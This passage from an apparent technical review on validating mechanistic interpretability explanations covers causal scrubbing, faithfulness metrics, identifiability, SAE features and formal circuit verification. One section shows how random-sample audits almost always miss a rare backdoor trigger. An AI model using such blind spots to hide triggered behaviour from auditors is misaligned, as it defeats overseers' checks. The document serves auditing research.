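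Swapping features between problems is a stricter test than checking the model's answers. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can get every ordinary answer right and still do badly on swaps, because it solves the problem in some other way. The pairs of problems have to be chosen carefully, because if both have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change, and swapping features that do nothing would count as a success.

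The table gives the benchmark's scores for Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, at the best layer for each method.

| What the tester swapped | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 65% | 84% | 83% |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 58% | 82% | 80% |
| Selected SAE features | 55% | 67% | 72% |
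| The whole activation vector | 45% | 72% | 62% |

The last row is a baseline, since copying a whole vector requires no theory of what the vector contains. It shows that a score of 72% can mean very little. DAS has an advantage because it learns its subspace from the hypothesis under test. The SAE features did worse than plain entries of the vector, which is disappointing because SAEs are supposed to find more meaningful units.

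The scores for the carry may be low because the model doesn't use a carry, or because it stores one in a form that these methods can't find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a competition based on the benchmark improved on the baselines with non-linear methods. But more flexible methods need more careful controls, because sufficiently flexible ones can get perfect scores even on untrained networks.

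The benchmark also discards prompts that the model answers incorrectly, so its scores are of limited use to an auditor who wants to explain a failure.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests one variable at a time, whereas Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis by making every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a small network reads three numbers and answers "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. The network receives (5, 6, 7). The tester can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number there is also greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's from any input. D then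 computes the answer from these replacement activations. The procedure works backwards from the output and applies the same rule to each part's own inputs, so a detailed hypothesis leads to many replacements in a single run.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes the replacement values from other real inputs because "C is irrelevant" means only that C's information about this input doesn't matter. Even if that is true, the network might still fail if C produced only zeros, which later parts may never have received in training.

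The researchers tried the method on a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. Their hypothesis named three important attention heads and described what each one computed. It kept 88% of the model's performance when they added details about how two of the heads performed their computations, 84% when they added details about the third instead, and 72% when they included all the details. They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which kept only 35% of performance on text where induction is likely to help. A more complicated version, in which the head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, among other changes, kept 86%.

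A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Also, if a hypothesis omits components that suppress the behaviour, scrambling them can improve performance, which can hide that the explanation is incomplete.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results. He had come to think that very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models were infeasible, and that researchers should judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of some toy models, including a model that does modular arithmetic. Shlegeris's advice makes sense for someone building a detector, but it helps less with an audit of why a model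 did something, because the reader still needs to know how good the explanation is.

### How much the tester's choices matter

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind an ablation test:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only one connection
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or a value from another prompt
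- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The original study of the IOI circuit reported a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead of whole components, the scores rose, and in one version the median was well above 100%. The scores fell when they either took replacement values from single prompts instead of averages or replaced activations at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

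The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

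They also studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because a program had generated its weights. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another prompt changes nothing, since the positions are the same in every prompt, but replacing them with zeros breaks the model. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under the second test. Both results are reasonable, because they differ only in whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

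Each score supports a more specific claim than "the circuit is 87% faithful". A useful entry would record that the circuit kept 87% of the average preference for the right name when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages at stated token positions.

Comparisons between circuits have similar problems. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from two versions of a model that predicts steps in logical proofs. The versions seemed to share most of their important attention heads, partly because many heads had tied scores and the software broke the ties in the same fixed order for both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Circuits can also contain parts that hardly matter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing 20% of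 the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model.

### What a shared benchmark can settle

MIB makes methods comparable by using the same prompts, replacement values and formula for all of them. It also removes the choice of circuit size by requiring each method to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and plotting faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR). The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD). A method whose circuits matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

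On IOI in GPT-2, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75 and several methods reach 0.02 or 0.03, which is good evidence of progress on that task. But results on one model can be a poor guide to another. Arad and colleagues report that a method that traces whole paths through the network has a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, where random circuits have a CMD of 0.72.

The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, one competition entry had a better CPR than plain attribution patching (1.22 against 1.00) but a much worse CMD (0.45 against 0.09). CPR goes up when circuits outperform the model, and the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 was 2.43. CPR is therefore useful for finding components that help with a task. CMD is the right measure of how closely a circuit matches the model, because it also penalizes circuits that outperform the model.

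Vaidyanathan and colleagues later changed what the benchmark measures. They point out that CPR and CMD give as much weight to the step from 50% to 51% of the components as to the step from 1% to 2%, although nearly every method does well by the halfway point. Their version gives small circuits more weight and adds scores for necessity and for damage to other tasks. A benchmark result is still only a rough guide for an audit, because the score applies only to the benchmark's tasks and the circuit in the audit needs its own test.

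### Which of the five dimensions are guarantees

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Example of a measure | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation between a method's importance scores and the measured effects of interventions | The scores predict what those interventions do |
| Completeness | Performance that remains when a reconstruction replaces the activations | The explanation leaves out little that matters on these inputs |
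| Stability | Agreement between runs with different random seeds | The result does not depend on an arbitrary setting |
| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity | Removing or isolating these components has a known effect |
| Human interpretability | Improvement in people's predictions of the model when they have the explanation | The explanation is useful to its readers |

Attribution faithfulness and causal validity are about the model, so they can be guarantees once the tester states the intervention and the inputs. Correlation alone is a weak measure of attribution faithfulness, because importance scores that are all ten times too large can still correlate perfectly with the true effects. Barez and colleagues therefore also suggest measuring the average error.

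Completeness is also about the model, but its scores depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, is 3.0 normally and 3.2 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. If replacing them with zeros raises the loss to 8.0, the SAE recovers (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 96%, of that increase. If the baseline is average activations instead and the loss rises only to 4.0, the same SAE recovers 80%. Another completeness measure, the share of variation in the activations that a reconstruction misses, is further from a guarantee about behaviour, because the missing part may be small and still contain the information that matters for a rare behaviour.

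Stability across random seeds is mostly a property of the method, since a procedure can give the same wrong answer every time. Instability is still a useful warning because it suggests that several explanations fit about equally well. Consistency across paraphrases instead measures whether an intervention has the same effect when the wording of the prompt changes. A good result extends a guarantee to more inputs.

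Explanations should be understandable to people, but people can find a false explanation clear and convincing. Testing whether an explanation helps readers predict the model's behaviour on new inputs is a partial check on its accuracy. If it does, it contains real information about that behaviour, though it may still be wrong about the mechanism.

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all five scores and acknowledge that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. This is sensible advice for comparing methods, but the scores should stay separate when they are used to draw conclusions about a model, because clarity and stability can't make up for a failed intervention.

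### What 300 matching prompts establish

Even a perfect score on a sample leaves room for exceptions. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from some distribution, and the explanation predicts the model's behaviour correctly on every one. If the explanation fails on a proportion p of that distribution, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

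The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on this distribution is below about 1%. The calculation needs a pass-or-fail result for each prompt. An average faithfulness of 100% is not enough, because scores of 50% and 150% also average to 100%.

Now suppose the model behaves differently when a prompt contains a trigger, and that one prompt in 100,000 contains it. The chance that the sample includes at least one such prompt is

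1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of cases, the tester would get the same perfect result whether or not the explanation was right about the trigger. It would take about 300,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including one. If a service received ten million prompts a day from the same distribution, about 100 of them would contain the trigger.

People who know about a trigger can also use it as often as they like, so its frequency in the test data may be a poor guide to how often it appears in use. More elaborate tests have the same problem. Causal scrubbing, for example, can only use replacements from the data that the tester supplies. Auditors may be much more likely to find a trigger if they search for unusual prompts instead of sampling at random. But if the search finds nothing, they can't use the 1% figure, which applies only to random samples. A mathematical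 proof that covers a whole range of inputs needs no sampling but is much harder to obtain. For ordinary tests, the record should state how many prompts the tester used, how the tester chose them, and how many failed.

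## Checking whether the evidence rules out rival explanations

An explanation can match a model on every prompt and still have rivals that match the model equally well. Testing more prompts can't rule out rivals that predict the same results as the explanation on every prompt.

Such an explanation is not identifiable, because the evidence doesn't single it out. Joshi and colleagues describe what the evidence can still establish in terms of equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available observations and experiments. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. Evidence may therefore show which class contains the true hypothesis without showing which member it is. That is harmless if the members differ only in trivial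 ways, but not if they would lead an auditor to different decisions.

### Rotating a two-dimensional representation

Suppose one layer of a model stores two numbers for each text, the first for sentiment and the second for formality. An enthusiastic text of average formality has the activation (5, 0), and a formal text with neutral sentiment has (0, 5). A researcher who doesn't know what the numbers stand for could describe the same activations with two other perpendicular directions, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). The enthusiastic text then has the coordinates (3, −4), and the formal text has (4, 3).

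The new coordinates lose no information, because

3u₁ − 4u₂ = (1.8 + 3.2, 2.4 − 2.4) = (5, 0).

Reconstruction is perfect with either pair of axes, even though each new axis mixes sentiment with formality. Examining later layers doesn't distinguish the two pairs either. If a later layer reads off sentiment, it gets 5 whether we describe that step as multiplying the original coordinates by (1, 0) or the new ones by (0.6, −0.8). Infinitely many other rotations would work too.

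The researcher needs an extra assumption to choose between the original and rotated axes. One option is sparsity, the assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sparsity favours the original axes here because they describe each text with one non-zero number, while the rotated axes need two. But if most texts had activations like (3, 4), which becomes (5, 0) on the rotated axes, sparsity would favour u₁, a mixture of sentiment and formality.

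A researcher who finds the right axes might still list formality first or measure sentiment on a different scale. These differences don't matter, so the researcher only needs to identify the axes up to order and scale.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In real models, nobody can list all the rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies networks small enough to search thoroughly. The first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

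They first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of the network as if it were a separate network, and 85 subsets gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if you count everything above 0.25 as "true", but AND if you count only values above 0.75, and both readings fit perfectly. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

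Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its internal variables in interchange interventions. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and their search procedure generates 56 such formulas. For this network they tested only two algorithms by hand. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

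As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping from an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The circuit counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For example, if a neuron never affects the answer, adding it to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The algorithm-first search is more convincing because it used interventions and counted only minimal mappings, which removes some of the duplication.

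The implications for language models are less clear. The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn up to four logic gates at once, so a model that has to do many things might have fewer rival explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

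In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. It is also hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation would have to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Getting a single explanation would also require assuming where the cut-off between "true" and "false" lies for each neuron. Nobody has shown that these two requirements together would always leave only one explanation.

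### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Researchers can choose the cut-off and, more generally, how to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if there are no restrictions on this translation, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm, so such an alignment is not evidence of how the network works.

For example, in the test of whether a model carries the one when it adds, an unrestricted mapping can act like a lookup table. When the tester copies the carry of zero from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, the mapping could supply the activations from 20 + 12. The model would then output 32, as the hypothesis predicts, and the test would count this as a success even if the model never computed a carry.

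The usual remedy is to assume that the model stores each variable in a linear subspace, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. This rules out lookup tables, but it makes the result depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which is only an approximation. A researcher who allows more complicated mappings needs other safeguards, such as testing the mapping on new inputs and checking that it fails on an untrained network.

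Testing on new inputs is important even for linear mappings. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, criticise an experiment that trained a DAS direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that passes such a test may match only a trivial algorithm that always returns the answer to the other prompt.

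### A patch that works through an unused route

The experiment they criticise comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, who argue that patching a linear subspace can change a model's behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden activations (x, 0, x), and the network calculates

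output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which is normally inactive, but the researcher sees exactly the output they would see if the patched direction normally carried the input.

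Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John. Several attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output the position of the repeated name, and the name mover heads in later layers use it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier research had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the position, first in this MLP and then in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

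| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's output weights multiply the disconnected part of the MLP direction by zero, so that part can't affect anything later in the model. At least three quarters of this MLP's dimensions are disconnected in this way. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after they removed the part that three name mover heads don't read. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the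 effect depends little on anything the MLP had learned.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. A small edit to an MLP's weights can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in those weights.

### Is the unused route an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" for these results. One of their objections is that the test that removes the disconnected part would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. They calculate that the third unit in the three-unit network keeps only 20% of its effect after this removal.

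The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the suspicious direction keeps 40%. If you rescale what remains to unit length, as patching along a direction normally requires, both directions keep their full effect. Neither version of the test favours the third unit, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't work in this network.

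Both groups also accept that the small network has more than one valid description. Rotating its hidden layer gives the suspicious direction the role of the third unit and makes one of the other two new axes disconnected and the other silent. The sentiment and formality example has the same ambiguity.

Makelov and colleagues reply that a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream. They think such a mixture would be a poor explanation because researchers have found that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs. Their conclusion therefore depends on the added assumption that the boundaries between the model's components are meaningful. They also find it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating heads would contain useful directions whose effects happen to cancel out. These are good reasons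 to doubt the MLP direction, but they don't prove it is irrelevant.

The other disagreement is about how to measure success. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer. A researcher who reported only the average change in preference could easily have been misled about the MLP direction, but reporting how often the answer changed would have made that mistake unlikely.

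The residual stream is the safest place for an auditor to search with DAS. Everything earlier layers have written at a token position passes through it there, so a route around the patch is less likely. If the direction is inside an MLP, the auditor should at least repeat the three patches in the table.

### Autoencoder features that depend on the autoencoder

SAEs need no hypothesis about the algorithm, but they rely on sparsity to choose the axes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether relying on sparsity leads to a single correct set of features. Such a set would have to be unique and complete, and none of its features could be a combination of simpler ones.

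Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no match in the SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so these features contained information the smaller SAE had missed. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of features matched, which suggests that most of the difference came from size.

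The largest SAE is not necessarily the best, because a large SAE can combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination and activate only "blue square". The second description is sparser, so training favours it, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

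To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of one with 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown was far from complete.

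You would have to assume a particular level of detail, such as separate colours and shapes, to restore uniqueness here. Sparsity can't supply that assumption, because the nine-feature description is sparser. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An auditor can do this, but the report should then name the SAE rather than refer to "the model's features".

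### Features that score well in untrained models

A separate question is whether SAE features reflect anything the model has learned. Researchers often judge features by automatic interpretability scores. A language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict which words in other texts will activate the feature. A high score means these predictions match the feature's activity well.

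Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared these scores for trained models and models with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models' original weights from before training.

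In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that an SAE can find a feature for a particular word even when the network has learned nothing, because each word appears only occasionally in ordinary text and a random network still transforms the same word in a consistent way. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, which suggests that they had become more abstract. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

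Heap and colleagues show that a high score leaves open a rival explanation, that the feature comes from the text and not from training. They do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features. It is better to test the rival explanation than to assume that an untrained model would score badly. Researchers can do this by training a second SAE on a randomised copy of the model and reporting both scores, ideally with a measure of how many different tokens activate each feature.

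### Pairs of texts that can identify the axes

Recovering hidden variables from unlabelled data is provably impossible in general without further assumptions. One way to add the missing information is to use pairs of inputs, as sparse shift autoencoders do.

In the example with sentiment and formality, suppose a researcher has many pairs of texts, some differing only in sentiment, with differences such as (2, 0) or (−3, 0), and others only in formality, with differences such as (0, 4). Each difference has one nonzero coordinate on the original axes but two on the rotated axes, so the researcher can choose the original axes without labels. It no longer matters if most individual texts are both enthusiastic and formal.

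The identifiability theorem for sparse shift autoencoders covers only the concepts that vary across the pairs, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the changes have to be diverse enough. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them and will identify something that is neither. An auditor who relies on the theorem should ask how the researchers collected the pairs. A feature for deception, for instance, would be in doubt if every deceptive text in the pairs were also about money.

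### Do papers state these assumptions?

All of these results are more informative when readers know what the researchers assumed. Lin and Liu, whose audits found no dedicated section on such assumptions, distinguish validation from identification. A validation score records an experimental result, such as a large effect from patching a direction. Identification requires a reason to think that only the proposed mechanism could have produced that result, such as evidence that the patch did not activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

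The first audit is more informative than the second. In the first, one person searched the main text of the ten papers, six of which discussed some of their assumptions outside a dedicated section. In the second, the coders saw only the titles and abstracts of the 30 papers and basic details such as venue and year. They could not have seen a section on assumptions, which would be in the main text, so the fact that they found none is almost no evidence about the papers.

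The coders agreed moderately on what type of claim an abstract made (a kappa of 0.56) and on whether it mentioned a test that could prove the claim wrong (0.52). Agreement was lower on whether papers used a validation score in place of an argument for identification (0.43), and lowest on whether they disclosed assumptions (0.26). Lin and Liu attribute the lowest figure to the papers' vague wording, but the lack of full texts could also explain it.

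Some of their descriptions of other work are inaccurate. They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace alone caused the effect, but Makelov and colleagues argue that this assumption can be false. They report that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, but the comparison that Leask and colleagues describe in most detail gives 43%. They say Trenton Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but that work used a one-layer transformer. They also criticise the original study of the IOI circuit for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

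These mistakes weaken the audit more than they weaken the accompanying proposal. Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They recognise that this could become boilerplate. Requiring a test makes that less likely, because a researcher who has to repeat a patch without its disconnected part may discover that the claim is wrong.

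### When a non-unique explanation is good enough

Some researchers doubt that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction, control or decisions. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Interpretability has also had practical successes without proofs of uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts from inside a chess program have helped grandmasters improve.

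This reply works when all the rivals lead to the same decision. Someone who wants to predict the output in the sentiment and formality example can use either pair of axes. But someone who wants to make a text more enthusiastic without changing its formality needs the original axes. Moving 5 units along u₁ adds (3, 4) to the activation, which changes formality more than sentiment.

Uniqueness also matters when an auditor wants to conclude that something is absent. Suppose developers find a circuit that reproduces an unwanted behaviour, then train the model further until the circuit no longer works. Unless it was the only circuit that could produce the behaviour, the auditor has to test for the behaviour again.

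## Proving an explanation correct over a range of inputs

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including rare ones that random testing would probably miss. So far, researchers have managed such proofs only for small networks.

### Comparing a circuit with the model across a region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verifiers to search for circuits. These are programs that can prove, for example, that small changes to an image never change a classifier's answer. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unwanted output. It proves that no input in the region produces that output, finds one that might, or runs out of time.

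A circuit is input-robust if

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. Suppose a model computes x + max(0, x − 1), and a proposed circuit leaves out the second term. At x = 1 both give 1, so a test at that point finds a perfect match. At x = 1.1 the model gives 1.2 and the circuit gives 1.1. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the circuit is therefore input-robust with a tolerance of 0.1 but not with 0.05.

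Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues use a "siamese encoding", which joins the model and the circuit into a single network with a shared input. In the example, the model's output ranges from 0.9 to 1.2 and the circuit's from 0.9 to 1.1. Based on these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 0.3, with the model at 1.2 and the circuit at 0.9. No single x produces both of those outputs, and the shared input lets the verifier take this into account.

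The result also depends on the values that replace the components outside the circuit. A circuit is patching-robust if it stays within the tolerance for every set of values those components can take when the model runs on an input in the region. To check this, the joined network takes two inputs, a fixed image for the circuit and any z in the region for the model. The circuit receives the other components' activations from the model's run on z. The tester no longer has to choose zeros, averages or values from another input as replacements, but still has to choose the region.

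Hadad and colleagues compared two searches for circuits in small vision networks. Both started with the whole network and tried removing one component at a time. The first search left a component out if the remaining circuit still matched the model on three images. The second left it out only if the verifier certified a match on every image close to any of the three, meaning that no pixel differs by more than a set amount.

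| Images | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Average time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

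The sampling search took less than a second on average. The certified circuits were all guaranteed to be robust, because their search kept only removals that the verifier had approved. The failures of the other circuits are more informative, but the comparison is harsh on the sampling search, which looked only at the three images themselves. Adding some randomly altered copies would probably have produced sturdier circuits, though without a proof.

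In a separate experiment on patching, circuits found with zeros or averages were robust in 33% to 63% of cases, and certified circuits were again about the same size. On CIFAR-10, however, every method kept about 65 of the 72 components. A certificate for such a circuit is valid but explains little, because the circuit includes nearly all the components.

### Four kinds of minimality

The whole network is always a perfectly faithful circuit, so a guarantee of faithfulness becomes useful only when the circuit is also small. Hadad and colleagues define four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

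v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components equals x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | {v₁, v₆}, where only v₁ is essential |
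| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃}, although removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | {v₂, v₄}, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂ and neither works alone |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five components changes the output. A search that starts with all six components and removes one at a time can remove only v₆, so it stops at these five even though one component would be enough.

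The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit, as adding v₂ to {v₁} does. Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that when faithfulness is monotonic, the same search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that requiring both kinds of robustness makes faithfulness monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and a single input in the patching region must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs there. The second condition is demanding because components that respond to the same input tend to vary together.

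Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that a circuit is as small as possible. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the match with the model, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, every faithful circuit has at least two components. In tests on the digit network, some circuits were as small as this kind of bound allowed.

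Even subset-minimality does not make a circuit unique. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. An auditor with a proof for one of the pairs would not learn from it that v₁ alone is sufficient.

### How hard it is to find small circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how much computation different circuit searches need in the worst case. Finding a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that matches a multilayer perceptron on one known input is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known algorithm finds such a circuit efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists.

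Requiring the circuit to match the model on all inputs makes the problem harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit can mean searching through every input. A network with 100 binary input variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Using a shallow network or accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest does not remove the difficulty in general.

Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are much easier to find. A researcher can list the components and remove the first half, then remove more if the circuit still works or put some back if it doesn't. Halving the number of components changed each time leads to a point where the circuit works but removing the next component in the list breaks it. For a network with 1,000 components, this takes about ten tests.

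Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the mixed record of ACDC, the algorithm that removes connections with little effect on the task score. ACDC runs too fast to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many parts that do nothing. That would fit the earlier finding that two published circuits contained connections that hardly mattered.

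These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Researchers can still find useful circuits in large models, but a claim to have found the smallest one needs its own proof.

### Shorter proofs from a better understanding

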